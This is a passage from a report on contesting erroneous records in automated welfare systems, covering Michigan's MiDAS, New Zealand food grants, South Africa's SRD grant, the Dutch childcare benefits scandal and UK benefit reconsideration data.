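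Many people never saw the questionnaire because MiDAS sent it to their online accounts, which were often dormant, and the agency did not follow up by email, post or phone, according to the summary in Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). Most claimants learned of the finding after the time for appeal had expired, while the agency took money from their wages and tax refunds. These too were allegations at that stage of the lawsuit, but other findings support them. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor concluded in April 2016 that the agency had not given people proper notice in 2014. In a later ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held that the forms did not adequately inform people that the agency was accusing them of fraud.

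The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from the state's first review, which found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The agency then reviewed every fraud finding that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Together that is about 44,000 reversals, or 70%. Investigators may have prevented some errors, but the cases they received may also have differed from the rest.

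A reversal did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. The agency maintained that most of the people concerned had been overpaid but had not intended fraud, though its evidence for this is thin, at least for the cases that investigators had handled. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a partial breakdown of those cases. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had spread a quarter's wages evenly across its weeks, a method also used in Robodebt, so wages from January could look like undeclared income in March. The agency dropped these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often failed to do so, and without those figures nobody could tell whether there had been an overpayment.

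The review is also a rare measure of how many people challenge a false record. Appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period, and nobody had appealed in another 62,784, so about 7% of the cases had gone through an appeal. The mass review covered the rest, and the agency began refunding more than $20.8 million.

In 2019, a federal appeals court allowed four claimants to sue agency officials for taking their benefits and tax refunds without a fair procedure. In 2023, the same court ruled for the remaining officials because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

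*Bauserman*, a class action in the state courts, ended in a $20 million settlement, and a judge gave it final approval in January 2024. The agency acknowledged that computer errors had led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people. But the settlement covered only those who had paid, or lost a tax refund, without a chance to be heard, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). The State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) says that a 2019 Michigan Supreme Court ruling had also reduced the number who qualified.

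About 3,200 people shared the settlement, an average of $6,250 each before any legal fees. Their lawyer told Bridge Michigan (2024) that each would receive more than they had lost. The payments came more than eight years after the agency switched off automatic fraud findings. The other 37,000 or so people got nothing from the settlement, although some had received refunds after the agency's review.

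### New Zealand's food grants

The HMRC and MiDAS records contained false information about people's lives, while New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development says its records misstated its own reasons.

The ministry offers Special Needs Grants to people who can't afford food in an emergency. Over six years, it refused more than 8,000 applications on the recorded ground that food was "not an essential need", according to documents described in 1News' *MSD told thousands food was 'not an essential need'* (2026). The ministry called this an administrative error. It said its staff had picked a refusal code meant for other payments, and that a wrong code did not make the underlying decision wrong. It also said the code appeared in only 0.094% of more than 8.5 million applications.

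That percentage understates the problem, because a refusal code can only appear on a refusal. The ministry says it approves 94–96% of food grant applications. If about 5% of the 8.5 million were refusals, nearly 2% of those refusals had the wrong code.

The ministry's explanation is believable because two known cases fit it. In April 2021, a woman who had asked for $20 learned by phone that she had spent earlier grants on vet bills, but the letter that followed gave the reason as "not an essential need". Newshub's *Ministry of Social Development clarifies food is 'essential'* (2021) reports that the ministry said someone had selected the wrong item from a drop-down menu and the system had apparently generated the letter from it. In January 2026, a student heard by phone that she had used up her $100 monthly allowance, then received a letter with the same false reason. The Spinoff's *Ministry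 apologises after beneficiary told food 'not an essential need'* (2026) reports that the ministry apologised to her and reminded staff to choose the correct code.

Two cases are not enough to show that the other 8,000 refusals were sound. The code does not show the real reason for a refusal, so someone would have to check a sample against call recordings or caseworkers' notes. A false reason also makes a refusal harder to contest. The student could easily have shown that food is essential, but this would not have answered an objection about her monthly allowance.

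The ministry had known about the fault since at least April 2021. Correcting letters one at a time left the option on the menu for the next busy official to choose, and removing it for food would have protected everyone. The ministry did not apologise when 1News published the total. Waatea News' *FOOD IS A HUMAN RIGHT* (2026) reports that the Child Poverty Action Group demanded an apology and argued that the numbers reflected deeper problems in the welfare system.

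### South Africa's closed appeals

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to about 8 million people who have too little to live on. To test whether applicants are poor enough to qualify, the government checks official databases, including tax and unemployment insurance records, and asks banks about money in the applicants' accounts. Under regulations from 2022, the bank check prevailed if it conflicted with the databases.

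The Institute for Economic Justice says that it and #PayTheGrants, another campaign group, challenged the system with affidavits from 79 grant applicants. The groups alleged that the bank check registered income that people had never received and counted transfers within a household twice. The government conceded in court that applicants could appeal but could not submit new evidence (High Court of South Africa, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, 2025). An applicant whose bank check showed money that never arrived therefore could not add the bank statement that would disprove it.

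In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala found several of the SRD grant regulations unconstitutional. According to Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025), he criticised outdated databases and crude means-testing, and required the government to consider new evidence on appeal. He also ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise the grant and the income limit over time.

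The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the campaigners said that the database checks had a 33% error rate and that 99% of applicants' appeals were rejected (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). Both numbers come from one side of the case. The high rejection rate is little evidence that the original decisions were right if the appeals only look at the same data again, because they will then usually give the same answer, right or wrong.

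The Supreme Court of Appeal had not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The government has extended the SRD grant until March 2028 and is waiting for the judgment before it completes the policy meant to replace the grant.

### Who has to prove the record wrong

In Britain, Michigan and South Africa, an official record that merely suggested a problem was enough to stop or refuse a payment. The person then had to prove there was no problem, and some had no realistic way to do so.

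| System | What the agency relied on | What the person had to do | What happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMRC, first rollout | Travel data suggesting a long absence | Document UK residence within a month | HMRC ended the benefit |
| MiDAS | A mismatch in income records | Answer a form that did not explain the suspicion | The software found fraud |
| South African grant | Bank or database records suggesting income | Appeal without new evidence | The refusal stood |

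Agencies have good reason to ask claimants for some of the proof, because claimants know where they live and what they earn. An agency that had to establish everything itself would miss many false claims. HMRC could not have identified the 9,300 ineligible claimants from departure records, because Britain doesn't keep any. But a request for proof is only fair if the person receives it, understands what the agency suspects and can obtain evidence that the agency will accept.

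The agency should also check its own records first. HMRC cleared 22% of the people it had suspended by checking PAYE records, without any effort on their part. The check misses self-employed people, and the simplified version gave claimants the benefit of the doubt. Still, Michigan's experience shows that much depends on who must produce the missing evidence. Many fraud findings there failed when the agency had to obtain weekly wages to support them.

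An agency also has to decide whether to keep paying while it checks whether a record is right. HMRC's first rollout stopped payments to about three eligible families for every two ineligible ones. Since March 2026, HMRC has restored the early PAYE check, added ferry and rail data, and given people a month to respond before it suspends payments. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives about £195 a month. At that rate, an extra month for all 9,300 ineligible families would have cost about £1.8 million, compared with the £60 million that HMRC estimates the first rollout saved. HMRC can also try to recover overpayments.

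It is too early to tell how much the new process has improved targeting. Marks reports that almost half of the first 650 or so closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. But HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries by then, and the early results of the first rollout were misleading. Its ineligible share rose from 8% in November 2025 to 41% by February, as the slower cases closed.

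Even if a person convinces one agency that a record is wrong, the record may stay in place for another agency to use. In October 2024, the Home Office introduced a new border watch-list system called Helios, in which staff could no longer correct entries themselves and had to ask whoever owned the source data. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reprimanded the department for this in November 2026. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) describes how border staff sent 87 correction requests in the first ten days to a team that could no longer act on them. The Home Office also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record to correct. The department introduced a temporary reporting system in October 2025. By March 2026, staff had used it to report more than 6,500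 incidents, and the department had removed about 5,000 incorrect records.

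## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and access to files

The Dutch tax authority required people to prove that they were entitled to their benefits, and took the money back when they could not. The government later reversed the burden of proof in its scheme to compensate them. If it could not produce a copy of a letter it claimed to have sent, it accepted the parent's account. Officials have since found large collections of records that neither the compensation scheme nor the parliamentary inquiries had used.

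### How parents lost their benefits

Childcare benefit helps working parents pay for daycare and childminders. The tax authority paid it in advance and settled the final amount after the year ended, so a parent who reported a change late could owe money without being dishonest. Until October 2019, the authority also applied an all-or-nothing rule, and the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, upheld it. If a parent had €10,000 in childcare costs but could prove payment of only €9,500, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit instead of just the part related to the missing €500.

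A risk-scoring model rated applications for the likelihood of errors, counting the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and staff manually checked those with the highest scores. Staff also kept a blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), which recorded suspicions, many of them unverified, about some 270,000 people. People did not know they were on it, and an entry could count against them when they asked for a payment plan. The Dutch data protection authority imposed a €3.7 million fine over the list in 2022. A separate team, CAF, investigated childminding agencies it suspected of organising fraud and stopped the benefits of many of their clients without assessing each family.

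Hakkenes (2026) explains in *Toeslagenouders opnieuw slachtoffer*, an article in the newspaper *Trouw*, that the tax authority assumed parents labelled with "intent or gross negligence" had made mistakes on purpose for financial gain. These parents could not repay the resulting debt in instalments, and if it ruined them, they did not qualify for debt relief.

A log of the model's scores could have shown only why staff looked at a family. The size of the debt came from a rule that the courts had approved, so a parent would still have owed the money even with a complete record of how staff applied the rule.

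Parliament investigated the scandal twice. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), published in December 2020, found violations of basic principles of the rule of law and criticised the tax authority, ministers, parliament itself and the administrative courts. The government resigned a month later. Parliament also held a broader inquiry into anti-fraud policy, known by its Dutch initials PEFD. Its 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), concluded that all three branches of the state had failed people and that a similar scandal could happen again.

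### Parents' files

On 11 November 2019, parents went to the tax authority and asked for their own files. State secretary Menno Snel promised to send them within a month, according to the MP Jimmy Dijk in *Toeslagenouders die benadeeld worden omdat hun dossiers niet worden verstrekt*, the record of a March 2026 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. The first files arrived with whole pages blacked out, and Snel resigned that December. Officials have good reasons to black out some material, such as details of other families, but parents cannot tell whether a blacked-out page hides those details or the reason they were suspected.

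In 2020, the government set up an organisation, UHT, to assess compensation claims. UHT later moved from the full "personal file", meant to contain everything the authorities held about a parent, to a standard "parent file" with the documents relevant to the compensation decision. The government's main argument for the narrower file is speed. The MP Henk Vermeer accepted in the debate that releasing everything could be practically impossible and could delay compensation for everyone. He added that parents who use a legal right to request specific documents should get them urgently.

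The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament of 17 March, reported that UHT needs about two months to compile even a standard file and that some 900 parents were waiting. About 320 of those files were complete except for an overview of payments and deductions, and UHT was producing 90 of these overviews a week. The finance ministry expected to supply about 3,000 files in 2026 and said that this work did not generally slow down the procedures.

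A standard file is a problem because UHT decides what is relevant before the parent has seen the rest. Another MP, Lisa Westerveld, asked why parents with a case before the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights received a much fuller file than parents dealing with UHT. If she was right, the extra documents existed and someone had been able to collect them.

### The memo on withheld documents

Parents can claim compensation for a wrongful "intent or gross negligence" label, so they need to know whether they had one and why. In September 2025, legal specialists at the benefits agency, which had split from the tax authority in 2021, wrote an internal memo about how colleagues handled parents' requests for this information. Hakkenes reports that staff did not supply the documents behind the label because of "an internal working arrangement". The specialists warned that this conflicted with the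 agency's duties under administrative law and would not hold up on appeal.

A ministry spokesperson told *Trouw* that the memo described a method from UHT's early days and that the aim had always been to comply with the law. Khadija Bozia, who chairs a working group of lawyers for the parents, said the practice was still going on in January 2026. According to Universiteit Leiden's *Parents in Dutch child benefits affair penalised again*, Ymre Schuurmans, a professor of constitutional and administrative law, called the practice unlawful and knew of no other government body that withheld documents so systematically.

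The law is less clear for parents who are told that they never had the label. Vermeer said that in these cases UHT had assumed there were no relevant documents, and that parents could not see how staff had searched. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Tijdlijn Opzet/Grove Schuld* (2026), an official timeline, lists two rulings from October 2025 that support the agency. A court in The Hague held that the underlying papers of the tax authority's collection centre were not part of the case documents. The Council of State then held that the centre's statement that it had found no label, together with a description of its search, was enough to refuse a claim.

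The Council of State's ruling concerned a negative result, so it gives little support for withholding documents from someone who did have the label. The ruling also leaves parents unable to check whether staff searched the right system under the right number. Westerveld suggested giving them a screenshot of the search results. A log entry with the system, date, search terms and result would serve the same purpose and take UHT very little effort.

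The warning was also slow to become public. UHT staff began the first version of the memo in February 2024, after questions from a lawyer, and managers discussed it that May and June. The 2025 version became public on 30 October 2025 through a request under the open-government law. In December, a lawyer posted about the earlier version on LinkedIn, and the ministry discussed additional documents with the lawyers' group. *Trouw* published its article in January. In February, Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible for compensation, told parliament that the agency had changed the arrangement, but maintained that it had always followed the law.

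Staff had therefore accurately documented the problem about a year and a half before anyone outside could read about it. The lawyers had been complaining throughout, so publicity may not have been the only cause of the change. Palmen had been in a similar position as a legal adviser at the tax authority in 2017, when she wrote a memo recommending compensation for parents in one of the CAF cases and her superiors did not act on it.

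### The data vault

In 2019, the tax authority was behind on deleting and archiving old files, which privacy and archive laws required. It moved them in bulk from a shared drive to an environment that staff could not open. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Update Datakluis* (2026), a letter to parliament of 15 April, reports that this "data vault" holds no fewer than 64 million unsorted files, including many copies. The authority replaced each file on the shared drive with a small HTML file that pointed to the new location.

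The PEFD inquiry demanded documents from the ministry in February 2021. Staff searched mailboxes, network drives and online workspaces, according to internal notes released by the Ministerie van Financiën (2026). But their search left out HTML files, so it missed both the pointers and the documents. Searches for the earlier parliamentary inquiry and for investigations of the FSV blacklist did not cover the vault either, although the government had mentioned it to parliament twice in 2019 as a privacy measure.

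Staff who were tidying the archives noticed suspicious folder names in July 2025. By the end of the year, two samples had confirmed that the vault held documents that PEFD should have received, alongside others that it had received. The Ministerie van Financiën's memo *Afronding inventarisatie/quickscan Datakluis Dienst Toeslagen* (January 2026) records the concern that some of the documents related to the childcare scandal. The ministry did not tell parliament about the rediscovered vault and the documents PEFD should have received until April. At that point nobody could yet search the text of the files, because the authority first had to index them. Officials had also found another closed collection, of mailboxes, that needed checking.

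Little of the vault's content is public. Joop's *En maar blijven liegen*, an opinion-site piece summarising RTL Nieuws reporting, mentions folders called "fraud", "enforcement coordination" and "Appelbloesem", the name of a childminding agency at the centre of the scandal. On 4 December 2026, the Ministerie van Financiën announced a first release under the open-government law in *Openbaarmaking van documenten over de datakluis* (2026). The request concerned whether officials should share documents from the vault, so the release will reveal more about their conduct than about the scandal. The samples prove that PEFD worked with an incomplete set of documents, but they do not show whether the missing ones would have changed its conclusions.

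It is also unclear whether anyone hid the vault on purpose. In April, the ministry said it had no indication of this. Joop reports that in September 2025 officials discussed telling the archives inspectorate, which was supervising the benefits agency more closely at the time. The advice was to leave the vault out of a letter and to phone the inspectorate only once the matter was about to become public. The inspectorate learned of the vault in April 2026. The ministry now accepts that it should have reported the discovery earlier, while the inspectorate calls reporting desirable but not compulsory. This is good evidence that officials deliberately kept quiet after the rediscovery, but it doesn't explain why the searchers missed the vault in 2021.

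The cabinet has since expressed regret for the delay in telling parliament (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet heeft spijt van niet eerder delen terugvinden 'datakluis'*, 2026). Two organisations representing hundreds of parents and business owners filed a criminal complaint against officials, accusing them of withholding or embezzling evidence, which carries up to four and a half years in prison (Dagblad010, *Gedupeerde ouders en ondernemers doen aangifte vanwege datakluis*, 2026). State secretary Eelco Eerenberg declined to file his own complaint while it was uncertain whether anyone had deliberately withheld documents (Nieuws.nl, *Eerenberg*, 2026).

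If the authority had deleted old files when their retention periods ended, some of the evidence in the vault might have disappeared lawfully. It survived because of a backlog, but in a form that an inquiry with the power to demand documents could not use.

### The letter register

Each year, the tax authority wrote to parents if it did not know their childcare costs, or if their figures differed from the childcare provider's by more than a set amount. The letter asked for the provider's annual statement. If parents did not reply, the authority sent a reminder. If they still did not reply, it reduced their benefit to match the provider's figures, or to zero if there were none.

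Staff ran this process with a database that the benefits agency still uses. For each parent, it holds the dates of the letters but not the letters themselves. If the parent returned the form, it also holds the hours of childcare, the cost and the provider's reference number.

UHT did not use this register when it assessed compensation, because the scheme's designers thought no such record existed. They had based the policy on the parents the CAF team investigated. Staff had handled those cases by hand, without a central record of correspondence, and the ministry says this led to a "widely shared assumption" that the records of the automated mailings were incomplete too. UHT therefore required a physical or digital copy of a letter before it would accept that a parent had failed to respond, but its systems contained copies only from 2017 onwards. If a parent said no letter had arrived and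 UHT had no copy, UHT believed the parent.

The policy also covered parents who said they had replied but whose reply was missing. This was reasonable because a reply could go unrecorded if the parent did not use the form, and staff had sometimes mishandled papers that parents handed in at an office.

Before 2024, UHT staff warned that it was implausible for so many letters to have gone missing, and one pointed to information about letters sent in a certain period. Managers reaffirmed the policy each time. In the summer of 2024, after a more concrete report about the register, they asked the government's internal auditors to examine the matter.

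### What the auditors found

Auditdienst Rijk's *Onderzoek database met administratieve vastleggingen van verzonden brieven en ontvangen reacties* (2026) examined the cases of 130 parents whom UHT had compensated because of supposed non-response. The auditors shuffled UHT's lists for each benefit year from 2007 to 2019, selected about a dozen parents for most years, and read their files to confirm the reason for the compensation. They then searched several sets of records for traces of each letter.

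| Record | First letters found (of 130) | Reminders found (of 129) |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in the register | 130 | 129 |
| Order to send the letter | 130 | 129 |
| Sign-off of the printed batch | 118 | 117 |
| Notice that the batch was ready to post | 120 | 129 |

The 130th parent had sent an incomplete reply and received a different follow-up letter. The gaps in the last two rows cover every sampled letter of one type in a single year, which suggests lost paperwork rather than unsent letters. Each letter also had at least one of the two confirmations. The auditors found no sign of returned mail for any of the parents and saw no reason to doubt the register's entries on sent letters.

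When a random sample of 130 contains no failures, the true failure rate is probably below about 2.3% (3 divided by 130, a standard approximation at 95% confidence). The sample gave similar weight to most years regardless of how many parents each contained, so this figure is rough. Still, the authority is very unlikely to have failed to write to a large share of the parents in this group.

The entries on replies are weaker evidence. UHT had compensated 124 of the 130 parents because it could not show that it had asked them properly for information. The register showed that 10 of the 124 had supplied some information. Others had replied after staff closed the register for that year, and their replies went straight to manual handling. The remaining six said they had responded in time. The auditors found no timely reply from them in any system, but could not rule out that staff had lost one.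 About a third of the 130 had told UHT that they had answered letters, so a missing copy did not always mean that a parent had denied receiving anything.

The files also showed that 56 of the 130 parents had lodged an objection at the time. In about half of those cases, the authority completed the procedure and still reclaimed an average of €4,000, because the advance had been higher than the parent's entitlement. Some of the other parents ended up with almost the full advance. UHT compensated all 56, including those who had already won back nearly everything and those who had owed money.

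The auditors could not establish who had been able to change the register between 2007 and 2019, because the retention period for the access records had passed. In October 2025, 15 employees could change it, and 11 of them could alter the "last modified" date with special software. Nobody could trace a change to an individual. The auditors saw no reason to suspect tampering, because the totals almost matched separate records kept by other departments. Comparing totals gives decent evidence against large-scale changes but would not reveal a few altered entries.

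In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter of 6 February, Palmen called the register accurate and complete, although the auditors had given no formal opinion and she acknowledged in the same letter that some replies were missing. She decided that existing compensation decisions would stand.

### How many recipients were not victims?

In June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents had not really been victims, citing seven closely involved sources and internal emails and memos (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). The sources said that these parents had each received €30,000 or more, and that senior officials and politicians had ignored warnings because they feared being accused of treating citizens unfairly again.

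The ministry called the account inaccurate and incomplete. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter of 3 July, Palmen explained that UHT does not record non-response as a separate ground for compensation. It is one possible sign of bias, which UHT assessed against five criteria:

- stopping the benefit without an individual assessment
- asking for too many documents
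- conducting a zero-tolerance investigation
- failing to ask for information that was missing
- refusing or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity

Once UHT had recognised a parent because of non-response, it did not look for other signs of bias, though the parent might also have qualified on other grounds. For example, a mother might have received the first letter, handed in most of her receipts at an office, and lost the whole benefit because one was missing. The register would show that the authority had written to her and might show no reply, but she would still have been a victim of the all-or-nothing rule.

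About 34,000 parents were recognised on the ground of bias for at least one year, according to *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Eerenberg (Financiën)* (Eerenberg, 2026), a set of answers to an MP's questions. NRC's figure of 20,000 could therefore be right, but only if almost 60% of those parents had no valid ground at all. The audit makes it likely that UHT compensated many parents on a mistaken assumption about letters. It cannot show how many of them had another claim, so the figure of 20,000 remains an estimate by insiders.

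The ministry is right that the register alone cannot establish the number, but wrong to suggest that everyone would have to be reassessed. A random sample of 400 of the 34,000 would give an estimate within about five percentage points, or 1,700 parents. UHT would have to interview the sampled parents again, which Palmen has refused to do because she does not want to cause unnecessary uncertainty. It could make participation voluntary and guarantee that parents would keep their money, but those with doubtful claims might be less willing to take part, and some files would still be hard to judge.

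### The register in court

In February, Palmen said UHT would use the register only in legal proceedings where there was a specific reason. By July, staff were routinely checking it in several kinds of case, including new applications, objections and appeals. Eerenberg gave the example of reassessing years for which a parent has not received compensation. The state had also used it in eight civil cases by the end of June. In all eight, UHT had compensated a parent for non-response and the register showed that the authority had written to the parent. Outside the civil courts, the government does not monitor how often staff use the register or with what result.

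The Central Netherlands District Court gave the first civil judgment on 24 June 2026, in a case brought against the state by the children of a recognised victim. According to *Vragen van het lid Ceulemans (JA21) aan de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ceulemans, 2026), the questions that prompted Eerenberg's answers, the family had already received about €718,000, most of it under settlements with the mother (€430,250) and the father (over €260,000). The court accepted the register as evidence but held that the children had not sufficiently shown which decisions were unlawful or why. It found no unlawful conduct, because the authority had written to the parents and they had not responded.

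Ceulemans argued that the judgment proved the compensation unjustified. Eerenberg replied that the civil court had not ruled on whether the mother was a victim under the compensation scheme, which is a matter for the administrative courts. He is right about the limits of the ruling, but his position is awkward because the state denied in court that it had treated the mother unfairly, while leaving in place the compensation it had paid for treating her unfairly. The family keeps the money in any case, and at the time of Eerenberg's reply it could still appeal.

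The register is more useful as evidence to the state than to the parents because it records outgoing letters more completely than incoming replies. An empty reply field could mean that the parent ignored the letter, answered after the register closed, or handed papers to a clerk who filed them badly. Eerenberg acknowledged that in the seven civil cases still pending it was impossible to establish whether the parents had replied. If a court treats an empty field as a failure to reply, it puts the parents back where they were when they lost the benefit. Parents should at least receive their own entries, the scanned post in the archive and an explanation of which replies the register leaves out.

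### What produced the redress

Records did little to start the accountability process. The authority had held the evidence for years without correcting anything. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, spent years contesting the decision to stop benefits for families at one childminding agency. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and MPs such as Pieter Omtzigt then turned a dispute about one group into a national scandal. Internal documents were important to their work, but they had to get them through leaks and by pressing the government for answers.

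In 2020 the government decided to compensate the victims, of whom it had expected several thousand, and to believe parents when its own files lacked the relevant information. This decision led to the largest collective correction. Parents did not need documents that only the state could supply, and poor record-keeping counted against the body responsible for it. A parent with no papers, no lawyer and a poor memory of a letter from 2009 could still succeed, which would rarely happen in an ordinary appeal.

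By October 2026, the budget was approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*, and some of the money went to people whose benefits the authority had cut correctly. Believing parents has not made the later stages quick. By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had applied for compensation for additional damage, such as the loss of a job or home, and only about 3,300 had received it. Records matter again at this stage because parents who repaid less than €2,000 a year for one or two years generally have to give further support for their claim that the debt caused the damage.

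Using the register from the start would probably have saved a lot of money, but a rule that anyone who had been sent a letter was not a victim would have repeated the authority's original mistake of treating a missing reply as proof. UHT could have checked the register first, told parents what it contained, and then asked about lost replies and the other signs of bias. That would have meant more work on each case but fewer payments to people who had not been wronged. It would also have required parents to trust a record held by the authority that had accused them, which few had reason to do in 2020.

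## What people and reviewers need from a record

Dutch parents spent years trying to get their files, but even someone with a complete file may be unable to use it. To use it, that person has to find the mistake and explain it to someone who can check it, while there is still time. To study what helps people do this, researchers have mainly asked them about hypothetical decisions. There is much less evidence on whether better records lead to more successful challenges.

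### What people say they need

*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays. A third knew little about AI, a third knew a moderate amount and a third knew a lot. The interviewers asked them to imagine that a city had caught them using a system that estimates how likely a reported home is to be an illegal holiday rental. Amsterdam had designed such a system but had not deployed it. Participants read a letter threatening a penalty of up to €21,750, then an information sheet summarising the system's entry in a public algorithm register.

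The sheet listed how much each factor had raised the risk score, such as +3.87 for the street code and +0.63 for the floor area, but this was not what participants wanted to know. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one said. All 21 put the reason for the accusation first, because their response depended on it. They might have broken a rule, held a licence that the city had overlooked, or never rented out the home. The weights don't distinguish between these situations, and an owner can't change a street code.

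Participants wanted to know more about the system when they could do more with the information. Those who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how it worked. Those who knew more asked about the data so they could look for bias or privacy problems. Only people with experience in AI fairness tended to want details of the model and its development. One participant suggested serving everyone by putting a diagram of the case first and the details at the end.

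Participants generally preferred a human reviewer, and many wanted help from an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. They would usually try to resolve their own case first, but thought challenging the system itself would be more feasible in a group. They felt correcting the system's mistakes was not their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take.

All the participants had degrees, and none faced a real penalty. A few said they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview, although reading it prompted some of their objections. A sick benefit claimant without a lawyer would probably want something even simpler. Still, the demand for a reason is credible because participants at every level of AI knowledge shared it.

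It also fits existing law. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) explains that people affected by an Australian government decision can request a statement of reasons, which should contain the findings on important facts, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. A list of factor weights is a poor substitute because it explains a score but doesn't establish that anyone broke a rule.

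### Perceived fairness and successful challenges

Existing experiments on explanations and appeal routes mostly measure whether people think a process is fair. In the dissertation *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025), online participants rated decision processes that differed in their explanations, human oversight and appeal routes. Explanations and appeal routes improved the ratings, but there was no evidence that human oversight did. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) interprets this kind of result as a sign that merely having oversight may not be enough. A later study in the dissertation did find a benefit from human involvement, and perceptions in that study depended on who made the decision, what type of model they used and where the data came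 from.

According to *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021), earlier research found that people consider an appeal less fair if the original decision-maker handles it.

None of these results shows that people with better explanations win more often. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, similarly objects that most studies treat explanations as ends in themselves instead of relating them to the right to contest a decision. Higher fairness ratings could be a bad sign, because people may be more willing to accept a result when the process seems fair. A clear and polite letter could therefore persuade someone to accept a wrong refusal.

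An agency could measure success by randomly sending claimants one of two versions of a refusal notice and counting how many wrong decisions it later corrected in each group. None of the studies above did this.

The closest field evidence comes from a change in procedure at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British welfare ministry. DWP has to reconsider a disputed decision before the claimant can appeal to a tribunal, and in 2019 it began contacting some claimants at this stage to collect more evidence. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) reports that the share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% in January 2019 to 39% in December. The figures cover Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit. There was no comparison group, so something else may explain part of the rise. But the rise suggests that many claimants had useful evidence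 and did not know DWP needed it, and DWP could have told them in a better notice.

### Universal Credit notices and journals

Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, runs largely online. Claimants can see their payment statements in an online account and exchange messages with officials in its journal. Child Poverty Action Group's *You Reap What You Code* (2023) assessed the system against rule-of-law principles and found several breaches of transparency. The charity wants the Department for Work and Pensions to publish the source code, because outsiders struggle to scrutinise the system without it.

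Publishing the code would help lawyers and researchers test whether the software follows the regulations. It would do little for a claimant whose payment fell because DWP counted her wages twice. She needs the statement or the journal to show which wages DWP counted, who reported them and on what dates.

It is hard to tell from official figures how often Universal Credit claimants succeed. A ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* shows that successful reconsiderations rose from 50,000 in 2019–20 to 110,000 in 2024–25, but it does not give the number of requests, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it. The minister Timms (2025) says in *Universal Credit* that 61,000 reconsiderations were outstanding at the end of October 2025. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, says that DWP has no deadline for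 these decisions and has lost some requests. JUSTICE heard of waits of up to six months.

Benefits and Work's *Almost 100,000 wait for appeal as success rates fall* reports that claimants won 48% of Universal Credit appeals at tribunal in one quarter, compared with 58% across all benefits. Claimants can also complain to DWP, which received 3,930 complaints about Universal Credit in the last quarter of 2025, 43% more than a year earlier (DWP, 2026). It fully or partly upheld about three in ten of those it closed.

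### Who challenges a decision

The PIP figures are more complete and cover decisions in England and Wales from January 2021 to December 2025. Officials decide these claims after a health assessment, so the figures show how people use benefit appeals in general, not how they contest decisions made by software.

| Stage | Initial decisions | Reviews of existing awards |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions after an assessment | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
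| Claimant asked for reconsideration | 20% of decisions | 12% of decisions |
| Reconsideration changed the award | 16% of those completed | 28% of those completed |
| Claimant appealed | 7% of decisions | 4% of decisions |
| DWP gave way before the hearing | 19% of appeals | 45% of appeals |
| Claimant won at the hearing | 65% of hearings | 80% of hearings |
| Tribunal overturned the decision | 3% of decisions | 1% of decisions |

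The 20% in the table is a share of all decisions, including awards that people had no reason to challenge, so the share among refused claimants may be higher. DWP refused 46% of the initial claims, or about 1.66 million. Even if all 710,000 reconsideration requests came from refused claimants, more than half of the people refused PIP did not challenge the decision.

Many other claimants asked for a reconsideration but did not appeal. Of the completed reconsiderations of initial decisions, 16% changed the award and 34% led to an appeal. At least half had therefore led to neither by March 2026, although claimants were winning about two-thirds of hearings.

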